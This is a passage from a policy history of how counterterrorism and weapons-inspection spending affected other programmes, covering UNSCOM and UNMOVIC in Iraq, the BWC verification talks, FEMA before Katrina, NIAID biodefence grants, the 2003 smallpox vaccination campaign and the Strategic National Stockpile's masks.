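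Officials could defend each of these purchases as protection against weapons, because a laboratory that can quickly identify natural anthrax can also identify an attack. The Epidemic Intelligence Service had relied on the same overlap in 1951. From 2003 Congress also allowed the programme to spend money outside the former Soviet Union, first to destroy Albania's chemical weapons, and the biological work later spread to Africa and Asia.

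Biology's share of the programme grew as the missile work ran down. This is relative crowding out by definition, but there is little sign that nuclear work lost money it could have used. Three of the four countries had no warheads left. Russia, where the remaining missile work was, let its main agreement with the programme lapse in 2013, and Washington could not have spent the biological money on dismantling Russian missiles once Russia no longer wanted the help.

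The best-known product of the biological work is the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia, a high-security laboratory that opened in 2011 and later passed to the country's public health service. In 2020 it did much of Georgia's COVID-19 testing. But its military funding has caused diplomatic problems. Russian officials have claimed for years that the centre works on weapons, and in 2022 they made similar charges about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine at the UN Security Council, which rejected their draft resolution. In August 2026 Russian diplomats were still pressing members of the Biological Weapons Convention to consider a Russian proposal on overseas military laboratories, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia has produced no good evidence for its charges, but they would have been harder to make if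 a health ministry had paid for the laboratories.

### The inspectors for Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was a temporary arm of the Security Council. From 1991 its task was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. No international body had searched a country for biological weapons before.

Iraq at first denied making biological weapons. UNSCOM's inspectors worked largely from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In April 1995 they told the Security Council that Iraq had a major biological weapons programme. Four months later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected and confirmed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) credits the discovery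 to "painstaking detective work" and says UNSCOM also uncovered secret dealings between Iraq and more than 500 companies in over 40 countries.

A letter that came to light after the 2003 invasion gives historians a rare chance to compare inspectors' findings with the inspected country's own list of what it had hidden. The head of Iraq's monitoring directorate sent the letter, which listed the hidden projects, to one of Saddam's sons just after Kamel's defection. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg 2004) reports that UNSCOM had found and destroyed every item on the list by 1998.

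UNSCOM's weakness was that it relied on inspectors lent by governments, some 3,000 over eight years. Iraq cited allegations that some of them were spying as grounds for expelling first the Americans and then everyone else. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC hired and trained its own inspectors as UN employees. It accepted tips from national intelligence services but promised not to share information in return. Some of its teams mixed biologists, chemists and missile engineers so that a clue about one kind of weapon would reach people who worked on another.

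UNMOVIC spent 111 days in Iraq before the invasion and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to arms verification specialist Trevor Findlay in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. Biological teams did 205 of the inspections. The inspectors reported no sign that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, though they had not resolved every old question. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which had 1,400 specialists and far more time, later failed to overturn that conclusion. Rosenberg puts UNMOVIC's spending for its year of inspections at about $80 million, including equipment and hired aircraft, while the survey group spent $300 million in its first three months.

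### Plans to make UNMOVIC permanent

UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the invasion, and never returned. The organisation stayed open in New York with about 60 staff, who studied satellite photographs, trained new inspectors and wrote up what they had learned. It also had arrangements with 11 laboratories and a list of experts on call. The list grew from 350 people in late 2003 to 383 by 2005, although none of them had any prospect of going to Iraq.

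France and Sweden, and later Britain, argued privately for a permanent body, as did several experts. The IAEA already covered nuclear weapons and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) covered chemical ones, but no international inspectorate covered biological weapons or missiles. The idea of a standing UN verification office was older than the Iraq war. Richard Butler, who had led UNSCOM, traced it to a mid-1990s committee under McGeorge Bundy, the former US national security adviser.

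Rosenberg, a biologist who chaired a scientists' working group on biological and chemical weapons, proposed a commission under the Security Council with 30 to 35 experts, fewer than 20 support staff and a long list of trained people to call on. Ron Cleminson, one of UNMOVIC's commissioners, wanted a core staff of 276. Rosenberg suggested that between crises inspectors could keep a database of suspicious sites, examine the reports that countries submit each year under the Biological Weapons Convention, help after a chemical or biological accident, and visit countries that wanted to clear themselves of an accusation.

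Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, found difficulties with each of the three possible homes for these skills. The UN's disarmament department was small and poorly funded, and moving the inspectors there would have given the General Assembly's finance committees control of the inspectors' budget. Developing countries on those committees might have cut spending on inspections that they feared would one day target them. The department also answers to the Secretary-General, who could have lost the trust of powerful governments if his own staff were investigating them. Findlay preferred to keep UNMOVIC and widen its mandate, but that needed a new resolution, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto. A new organisation would have faced much the same obstacles.

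Iraqi oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, but no other country would pay for its own inspection, so using the inspectors elsewhere would have required new funding. Findlay suggested an endowment from wealthy governments and foundations. The missile experts would also have had no rule to enforce outside Iraq, because the 150-kilometre limit on Iraq's missiles was a special order of the Security Council and no general treaty restricts missile ranges.

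France favoured a permanent body but worried that training inspectors from many countries would spread knowledge of how to make the weapons. Rosenberg also asked whether such inspections could work without the threat of war. Iraq had accepted UNSCOM after losing a war and had cooperated with UNMOVIC while American troops gathered on its borders. A standing inspectorate would usually have had to ask for access, and a government with something to hide could have refused.

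American opposition prevented the creation of a permanent body. The Bush administration would not discuss one until its own search of Iraq was over, and by 2005 it wanted to wind UNMOVIC up. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a resolution to widen the commission's mandate or abolish it, so it stayed open without new work. Findlay had warned in 2004 that its best people would leave in such a stalemate. Iraq's ambassador complained that the inspectors were costing the country about a million dollars a month, according to VOA, the American broadcaster.

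On 29 June 2007 the Council voted 14 to 0, with Russia abstaining, to end UNMOVIC's mandate. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records the debate. Britain, which had backed a permanent agency in 2003, sponsored the resolution with the United States, and France voted for it. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had never certified Iraq as disarmed. Indonesia hoped that the UN would retain the inspectors' expertise, but the resolution only encouraged member states to maintain similar expertise themselves. The Council sent the unspent money to Iraq's development fund.

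### What closing UNMOVIC lost

Some of the inspectors' knowledge survived on paper. Two days before the vote, UNMOVIC published a history of more than 1,000 pages covering Iraq's weapons programmes and the inspections, after removing details that might help others build weapons. UNMOVIC's full archives stayed closed for the same reason. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* (2007), only 14 employees remained by late July, to put the records in order. The Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) still listed how to keep the expertise within the UN as an unsettled question.

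The closure left no international inspectors with authority over missiles or biological work in Iraq. Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's last head, told the Council that he did not know the whereabouts of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and weapons uses. He also warned that insurgents, who had already put chlorine in bombs, might obtain more toxic agents. These gaps mostly date from the 2003 invasion, after which UNMOVIC could not visit the country, so the 2007 vote did little to widen them.

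The greater loss was a trained group that could investigate a suspected germ weapons programme in any country. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological or chemical weapons, with experts nominated by governments, but this power does not cover making or storing them. Rosenberg proposed in another Acronym Institute article that the Secretary-General hire former UNMOVIC staff to improve these arrangements. Some individuals did go on to similar work. Åke Sellström, the Swedish scientist who led the UN's investigation of chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, had worked with both UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. A few experienced people can lead a mission, but it is much harder to quickly assemble a team that has trained together for years.

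Supporters of a permanent body may have overestimated what it could have done against a hostile government, because its record came from a defeated country under threat of attack. They had a better case for voluntary visits. When Russia accused Ukraine in 2022, a UN biological team with an established reputation could have accepted an invitation to the laboratories and published what it saw. Russia might well have dismissed the findings, but other governments would have had better evidence than competing statements from Moscow and Washington.

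### Naming culprits for chemical attacks

For chemical weapons, governments did strengthen an existing inspectorate after a series of attacks. The OPCW opened in The Hague in 1997 to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its founders modelled it on the IAEA. Its inspectors oversee the destruction of chemical weapons and visit industrial plants, and its fact-finding missions investigate reports of attacks. During the war in Syria, these missions could establish whether chlorine or sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to identify the attackers.

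From 2015 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN did name those responsible, until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017. The following spring, a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, and there was another attack in Syria, at Douma. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 at a special session to let its own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty. In April 2020 the new investigation team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

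Like the IAEA's steps, this expansion followed a shock and concerned the hazard the organisation was created to address. But a large minority opposed it, and it passed because OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds majority when they cannot reach consensus. Moving the question from the Security Council to the OPCW meant that Russia could not veto it.

### A treaty without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, so they cannot bypass an objector in this way. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto or an ally with one. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, Findlay (2020) contrasts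 the convention's three-person support unit with the standing secretariats that monitor nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

Part of the reason is technical. Nuclear inspection depends on accounting for material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and an operator should be able to say where every kilogram is. Inspectors can't track bacteria this way, because someone with a small vial of the right strain can quickly grow a dangerous quantity, destroy it before an inspection and start again afterwards. The fermenters used to grow bacteria also make vaccines, antibiotics and animal feed, and Iraq passed off its main anthrax factory as a feed plant.

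Doctors and vets need samples of the diseases they treat, so possessing a dangerous microbe does not prove that a weapons programme exists. The Iraq Survey Group announced evidence of suspicious biological research in 2003, but Rosenberg notes that US government experts doubted it, partly because some of the microbes cause diseases that occur naturally in Iraq.

UNSCOM's record suggests that inspectors can work despite these difficulties. They could not count germs, so they traced purchases, questioned scientists and checked their answers against documents. A treaty inspectorate could do the same if governments gave it similar access. Few governments would accept this routinely, because inspectors would see drug companies' secrets and the work of military laboratories that develop defences against germ weapons.

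In the 1990s, after the Soviet programme became known, negotiators drafted a compromise protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The new Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, and the talks stopped that year. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. Wasil and colleagues cite the concern about proprietary information in particular. The two objections are hard to satisfy together, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more secrets.

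No existing body was an easy substitute. The IAEA's statute confines it to nuclear matters. The OPCW's treaty covers biological toxins such as ricin but not bacteria or viruses, and Rosenberg pointed out that any joint inspection work beyond its mandate would need its members' approval and extra training for its inspectors. The World Health Organization (WHO) sends staff to outbreaks, but she observed that it would not investigate unnatural causes. It has good reason not to, since a government that expects doctors to report it for making weapons may not let them in during an epidemic. Using the WHO to inspect for weapons could therefore have weakened its original work, even if it cost no money.

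These organisations take part in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) at most as observers. The IAEA, the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization applied for observer status at the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025). So did the International Science and Technology Center, which Western governments and Russia founded in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

### The biological talks in 2026

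In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention broke what the chair of their review conference called a 21-year deadlock. They set up a working group with 60 days of meetings to agree on improvements to the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group failed to finish in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and met again in February and August 2026. By the end of August delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, at least informally.

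That figure makes agreement look closer than it was, because the outstanding passages contained the disputes that delegates had put off, including the role of consensus. Members that want more flexibility complain that consensus gives any one country a veto, while others regard it as the foundation of international cooperation. In February members also disagreed over whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member.

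Iran and Russia have raised the most objections to the package as a whole. Countries have also long disagreed about trade. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while exporters insist on the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

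The draft would set up a body to advise on scientific developments, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. Even full agreement on it would not create inspectors. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants decisions that the 2027 review conference can put into effect at once, because the following conference is not due until 2032.

The talks also compete with nuclear diplomacy for diplomats and their time, a shortage that does not appear in either treaty's budget. Guthrie noted in February that many of the delegates would spend much of the spring on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which ran for almost four weeks. Some countries send only one delegate to the biological talks, and those delegates could not follow all the small groups into which Meyer divided the August session.

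The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Guterres told the delegates in a video message that the convention provides no way to verify compliance. Some delegates had already begun privately discussing taking the subject elsewhere if the session failed. The obvious candidate was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and underlies the Secretary-General's power to investigate attacks. Governments could strengthen those investigations without reopening the quarrel over trade, because the protocol has no clause on technology sharing. But it bans only use, so investigators would still have no authority over a country that was making the weapons but had not used them.

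## Terrorism money in disaster and health agencies, 2001–2020

The biological talks in Geneva have never had much money. The US Congress responded to the September 2001 attacks, and to the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, by spending billions of dollars on defending against terrorism. Much of the money went through agencies that already dealt with hurricanes, infectious disease or routine vaccination. Auditors, scientists and managers publicly argued over the budgets, often line by line, so these agencies offer the best historical evidence on crowding out.

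### FEMA inside Homeland Security

In 1996 President Clinton raised FEMA's director to cabinet rank. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved the agency into the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where its director became an under secretary. Senators who wanted FEMA to be independent again described this loss of rank in their additional views to the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

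President George W. Bush proposed that FEMA run all preparedness for terrorism, so that states would deal with one office for every hazard. Congress instead gave that work to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came over from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. In September 2003 Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, decided to move most of the remaining state and local grants there too. He overruled FEMA's director, Michael Brown, who had warned him that separating preparedness from response would produce "an ineffective and uncoordinated response", according to the House select committee's report on Katrina, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). By 2005 FEMA no longer ran the main grant that paid for state emergency planners.

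*Homeland Security* (2005), a Government Accountability Office report, found that the two largest terrorism grants for police, fire and medical services grew from a combined total of about $130 million in fiscal 2001 to almost $2 billion in fiscal 2005. A third terrorism programme added $400 million. Grants for all hazards came to about $960 million in fiscal 2005, so terrorism programmes received almost three-quarters of the money. All-hazards grants had also grown since 2001, but more slowly, so they were crowded out only in relative terms.

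The growth was not secure. Grants to fire departments, the largest of the all-hazards programmes, fell from $750 million in fiscal 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the White House asked for only $500 million for 2006. The main planning grant did better, rising in Louisiana from $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005. However, those totals include the state's matching money, and state officials said the grant covered only about half of what they needed.

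DHS officials replied that terrorism money also prepared people for storms. GAO's auditors gave this some support. Of the 36 things the department had said emergency services should be able to do, they judged that 30, such as search and rescue or running an evacuation, applied to any disaster. Of the other six, five concerned preventing attacks and one concerned protecting critical infrastructure.

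The five-sixths figure counts skills, and it doesn't show that five-sixths of the money was useful in a flood. The department derived its list of skills from 15 imagined emergencies, 12 of them terrorist attacks. Of the 39 emergency services that answered the auditors' question, 31 disagreed that the department's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. The auditors didn't choose their interviewees at random, so the proportion may be different nationally, but the complaint was common enough that the department advertised more flexible rules for 2005.

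Under the older rules, federal officials refused to let Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's homeland security director, spend grant money on inexpensive flat-bottomed aluminium boats that police and firefighters could use for flood rescues. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the Office for Domestic Preparedness, said that cities could buy anything for natural disasters that would also serve in an attack, and that some of them read the rules too narrowly. Her point holds for radios, since her former office's 2004 grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment, which any emergency service can use. But the office also counted $140 million of chemical protection suits as dual-use equipment, and those do little for a flooded city.

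Exercises were easier to adapt to other hazards. Alabama ran or joined about 50 a year, and federal rules required nearly all of them to include a terrorist threat. A team can practise evacuation and sheltering whatever disaster the script describes, so the requirement probably did little harm to preparation for other disasters. The state's officials mainly objected that the rules steered them away from the hurricanes they expected.

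### What FEMA itself lost

The grants went to states and cities, and there is better evidence of absolute crowding out in FEMA's own readiness. In a memorandum of March 2005, five months before Katrina, Brown said that the agency had lost $80 million from its operating budget in fiscal 2003 and $90 million in 2004. The department's chief financial officer, Andrew Maner, denied that these were cuts, saying that the money had followed work that other offices now did for FEMA or had paid to set up the new department.

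The department gave the House committee an itemised list that partly supports each man's account. Of the roughly $170 million, about $82 million went with functions that had moved elsewhere, namely preparedness work and the auditing of disaster spending. The other $87 million or so consisted of contributions to the department's start-up costs and central services, a general reduction for departmental management, and $5.5 million for a shortfall at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers. Only that last item went directly from disasters to counterterrorism. FEMA lost far more to the cost of running a large new department, and some of that was leftover money from the 2002 Winter Olympics.

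The effects on response teams are clearer than the budget accounts. William Carwile, who led the federal response to Katrina in Mississippi, told senators that FEMA had once kept a hand-picked national team of about 125 people and exercised it regularly. After 2002 the teams lost their funding and their dedicated satellite equipment. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field officers warned Brown in writing that the teams were not ready. The House committee found no sign that anyone acted on the warning.

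Planning for New Orleans was also underfunded. FEMA requested $4.5 million in the fiscal 2005 budget to write plans for the country's five most endangered communities but did not get it, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006). FEMA cut other programmes to pay for one exercise, "Hurricane Pam", in July 2004, when more than 350 officials worked through a simulated storm that flooded the city. A follow-up planned for April 2005 would have covered transport, communications and security, but FEMA's leaders never approved the money. The whole project cost $1.5 million, while DHS was giving out billions in grants.

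Some of the decline started too early for terrorism to explain it. FEMA stopped holding large natural-disaster exercises in 1998 because some of its staff thought smaller ones were better value. Over the ten years to 2005, its exercise budget fell by more than 90 per cent, to under $200,000, which would not pay for a single large exercise. The trend from the 1990s suggests that the merger sped up a decline that FEMA's own managers had begun, so comparing only 2001 with 2005 would overstate the effect of the war on terror.

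### Katrina and its other causes

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, and the storm killed more than 1,300 people. FEMA had about 500 vacancies, and eight of its ten regional offices had acting directors. Carwile borrowed staff from the Forest Service and from city fire departments, and said he still never had enough people.

There are good reasons to doubt that the focus on terrorism was the main cause of FEMA's failures during Katrina, although critics of the merger treated the storm as proof that terrorism work had ruined the agency. FEMA does not build levees, and its earlier storms were much smaller. The Heritage Foundation argued that the agency had never had the resources for a catastrophe of this size, even before 2003. The inspector general found that FEMA gave more support than in any previous disaster, but delivered much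 of it slowly and could not keep track of supplies. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reported that the Senate committee thought Brown lacked the leadership skills for his job. The committee also found that New Orleans had promised to help people without cars leave but had no working plan to do so, and that Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility for evacuation but prepared nothing.

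The follow-up to the Hurricane Pam exercise might have exposed the gap in transport, which was on its agenda. But it would have met only four months before Katrina, and nobody can say whether the state would have found buses and drivers in that time. The response teams are a stronger case. They were ready in 2002 but not in 2004, and officials had warned in writing that readiness had declined. Trained teams would probably have brought order and supplies sooner in the first week. They could not have saved people who drowned on the first day, and no one has produced a credible estimate of how many later deaths they would have prevented.

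FEMA coped when four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004. Dave Liebersbach, president of the association of state emergency managers, told a House subcommittee in April 2005 that this success rested on programmes from before the merger. He predicted that the agency would fail a similar test in five years if nothing changed. Four months later, it failed in its response to Hurricane Katrina, which was a harder test.

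The grants show relative crowding out. The response teams and planning show moderate absolute crowding out, much of it from the merger's overheads and the transfer of functions elsewhere. Terrorism was the reason for the merger, so those losses are partly due to it too, but a department formed for another purpose would also have taken money from its member agencies to pay for its headquarters.

### The law of 2006

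By the end of May 2006, members of Congress had introduced 11 bills to reorganise emergency management, eight of which would have made FEMA independent again (Congressional Research Service, 2006). PBS News Hour (2006) reported that the most drastic of the Senate committee's 86 recommendations was to abolish FEMA and replace it with a National Preparedness and Response Authority.

Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act at the end of that September and kept FEMA in the department. The act gave FEMA back most of its preparedness work, including the grants, and made its head the president's principal adviser on emergency management. It also required the head to have experience in the field. The act's most unusual clauses bar the secretary from significantly reducing FEMA's functions or giving its assets to another part of the department for continuing use, though temporary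 staff loans are allowed if they do not weaken FEMA's work.

This kind of ring-fencing is meant to prevent crowding out, and its results have been mixed. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) reported progress in many areas but found that FEMA was not fully prepared for a catastrophe. More recently, House Transportation Committee Democrats have accused the department of diverting FEMA's resources to large-scale immigration enforcement. They are the opposition, so their account needs checking against the department's, but the accusation suggests that the 2006 clauses did not settle the matter.

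### The microbiologists' letter

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), took on most of the civilian research against germ weapons. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in fiscal 2001 to more than $1.1 billion in 2003. In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, published in the journal Science in March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists, including Altman and Bassler, complained to the NIH director that biodefence had drawn money, institutions and investigators away from other work on microbes.

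By their count, NIH grants that mentioned the main bioweapon germs rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 between 2001 and January 2005. Over the same periods, grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, and grants on model microbes, the harmless or well-understood species biologists use to learn how cells work, fell from 490 to 289.

NIAID replied in detail that month in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It said that the government had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research and would otherwise have given it to the Department of Defense or Homeland Security, and that non-biodefence research had grown. Some of its figures follow; the 2005 grant numbers are estimates.

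| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget ($m) | Other NIAID budget ($m) | Biodefence project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

By NIAID's own figures, research outside biodefence fell from 98 per cent of its budget to 61 per cent but gained about $900 million. The rest of the NIH offers a rough guide to what would have happened without the bioterrorism scare. Between 2000 and 2005, spending outside biodefence grew by about 52 per cent at NIAID and about 50 per cent across the NIH. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other research, that research should have grown more slowly than research at institutes that received little biodefence money.

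NIAID also criticized how the letter's signatories had counted grants. It said they had looked at grants from four review panels, though 21 to 30 panels handled bacterial physiology in those years. They had relied on a database of abstracts, in which many more grants mention plague than study it, and had compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter.

The later period was shorter than five years, which explains some of the decline in grants but not most of it. If it had run for the full five years at the same rate, grants on model microbes would have fallen by about 32 per cent instead of 41, and grants on other disease-causing microbes by about 16 per cent instead of 27. The narrow choice of panels matters more, because applications might have moved to panels that the signatories did not count.

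Even so, the reply does not fully answer the complaint, because the institute's non-biodefence total includes AIDS, malaria and much else, and could have grown while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID's count of all bacterial physiology grants rose, but it seems to include grants funded with biodefence money, and NIAID gave no separate figure for the model microbes. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists at the NIH itself soon complained as well that the agency was neglecting basic science. Researchers also move to fields where grants are available. NIAID did not deny that some had moved, and compared this to influenza specialists turning to SARS in 2003.

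The label "biodefence" was broad, which supports the institute's case. The list of eligible germs had more than 50 entries, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, Salmonella and the SARS virus. A microbiologist working on food poisoning could benefit from the new money without handling anthrax.

There was one plain case of absolute crowding out, in which biodefence took money from other research. The White House budget office told NIAID to pay for the development and purchase of 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Congress refused the extra money because it did not think the NIH should buy medicines, but the order stood. The institute's director, Anthony Fauci, called it an "unfunded mandate". *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reported that the vaccine would cost $233 million over two years. For the first year, the institute took half the money from biodefence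 and half from AIDS and other research, and it shortened new grants by six months. If the cost was split evenly between the two years, research outside biodefence lost about $58 million in the first, a little over 2 per cent of its 2003 budget.

The signatories were right about shares of funding across the field but probably wrong about totals. It is still unclear whether basic bacteriology lost money outright, because neither side published the count that would settle it.

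### The smallpox vaccination campaign

Laboratory scientists could apply for the new money, while nurses in county health departments were told what to do. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate volunteer health workers against smallpox so that they could respond if terrorists released the virus. Smallpox had not occurred anywhere since the late 1970s, and the vaccine carries a small risk of serious illness.

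Officials and auditors disagreed about how many people the campaign aimed to vaccinate. The government's vaccine advisers at first considered 15,000 to 20,000 people, according to Government Executive (2003), but states then drew up larger teams. The National Academies' *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) records a statement by Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, that the states planned to offer the vaccine to 439,584 people. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) put the target at about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, followed by as many as 10 million more health and emergency workers. Once the campaign was failing, a spokesman for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention denied that 500,000 had ever been the target (Government Executive, *CDC says it never aimed for 500,000 smallpox vaccinations*, 2003). The denial makes little difference to the campaign's planned scale, because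 the states' own estimates added up to nearly that number.

Smallpox vaccination began on 24 January 2003 with four doctors in Connecticut. After ten weeks the states had reached about 6 per cent of the target. By the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine, and the National Academies noted that the government had never given a clear scientific rationale for the programme. Many hospitals and nurses hesitated because of side effects, and the government did not propose compensation for injured volunteers until March, six weeks after the first vaccinations.

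Each vaccination site needed nurses to screen volunteers, give the vaccine and watch the wound for weeks, and health departments took most of them from other duties. The National Academies' *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Smallpox Vaccination Program*, written while the campaign was under way, quoted an earlier warning that some new funds had gone from "multipurpose infrastructure building to single-agent preparedness". It also cited concern that smallpox had drawn attention away from other germs that terrorists might use. The campaign may therefore have taken resources from preparation for anthrax and plague as well as from clinics and childhood vaccination.

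It is hard to say how much routine work stopped, because no one kept a national count of the hours. This can reasonably be called absolute crowding out for the first half of 2003, since nurses could not do both jobs at once and the departments had little time to hire more. The damage probably did not last, as the campaign faded within months.

By contrast, much of the other bioterrorism money went to things that were useful in any outbreak. Congress gave state and local health departments about $1 billion for preparedness in 2002 and continued to fund them in later years. They spent much of it on epidemiologists, laboratory equipment and alert systems. Health departments were tracing suspected SARS cases in the spring of 2003, while the smallpox campaign was still running. That June, monkeypox, a relative of smallpox, spread from imported rodents to pet prairie dogs and then to dozens of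 people in the Midwest. Officials gave smallpox vaccine to some of those exposed, and laboratories that had prepared for a smallpox attack could test for monkeypox.

Most of these departments would not have received federal money on this scale for ordinary outbreaks. The vaccination drive was the least reusable part of the programme because it assigned scarce nurses to a single virus. Paying for more staff who could investigate any disease would have built more lasting capacity, as the Epidemic Intelligence Service had done in the 1950s.

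### The Strategic National Stockpile

In 1999 Congress told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stockpile medicines and vaccines against "potential biological, disease and chemical threats to civilian populations" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile*, 2023). Congress enlarged the stockpile after the anthrax letters. Its mandate included disease from the start, but fear of an attack explains its founding and most of its purchases.

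In 2009 officials used the stockpile for a different purpose, responding to the H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic. They sent out more than 85 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles from the air, and nearly 20 million other pieces of protective equipment. It was the largest deployment in the stockpile's history. The figures in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* give a higher total for N95s, about 98 million.

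Nobody substantially replenished the national stockpile's masks, although the trade association for protective equipment called for restocking in mid-2009 and state health officials recommended it in 2010, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the health secretary, Alex Azar, told senators that the stockpile held 30 million masks and that the country would need at least 300 million. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* puts the number of N95s at about 12 million, so Azar's figure probably included simpler surgical masks.

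From fiscal 2015 to 2021 the government committed nearly $5 billion to the Strategic National Stockpile outside its COVID-19 funds, according to GAO, and the Congressional Research Service found that three-quarters of it went to anthrax and smallpox. *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021) describes the newspaper's finding that nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget over about a decade bought anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The newspaper also found that masks and other pandemic supplies repeatedly lost out.

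Officials defended the choice by saying that they had only about $600 million a year and had to put lifesaving drugs and equipment first (The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020)). This defense has some merit. Hospitals buy masks every week, so manufacturers will keep making them, but almost nobody except a government buys anthrax vaccine. If the stockpile had stopped ordering it, the only American supplier might have closed its production line. Former managers add that they meant the stockpile to help states that had used up their own stores, not to supply the whole country for months.

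Congress also gave the stockpile less than officials requested. In 2011 the Obama administration asked for $655 million, up from a previous budget of under $600 million, partly to replace supplies used in the pandemic. But Northwest Public Broadcasting (2020) reported that the stockpile received no large funding increase between 2009 and 2020.

A tight budget seems to be only part of the explanation. At about a dollar each, a high estimate for the years before 2020, replacing 85 million masks would have cost $85 million, less than 2 per cent of what the stockpile received over ten years. Even buying 300 million masks twice in that period, because they keep for about five years, would have taken around a tenth of the funding, plus storage costs. Managers could easily have covered this by giving up a modest part of the anthrax order, but they decided not to.

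Preparing for bioterrorism crowded out preparing for pandemics. The stockpile supplied equipment it already had during the 2009 pandemic, but afterwards its budget went back to the attacks it was founded for, and it held far fewer masks in 2020 than in early 2009. Yet without the fear of bioterrorism there might have been no stockpile, and no 85 million masks to hand out in 2009. The stockpile therefore improved pandemic preparedness, but its managers let that gain shrink.

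The 85 million missing masks could have covered many of the worst weeks in March and April 2020, when doctors and nurses were reusing masks made for a single patient. They would not have prevented the shortage, because they amounted to less than a third of Azar's figure of 300 million and hospitals around the world were buying at once. Congress gave the stockpile $17 billion that March, nearly thirty times its usual yearly budget, but by then manufacturers had few masks left to sell.

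## Monitoring networks and treaties used for other hazards, 2004–2016

Agencies can share data across hazards more easily than masks or nurses, because an agency that sends out a copy of its data still has the original. The network built to detect nuclear tests could therefore also help with tsunamis and reactor accidents at very little cost.

### What the test-ban stations detect

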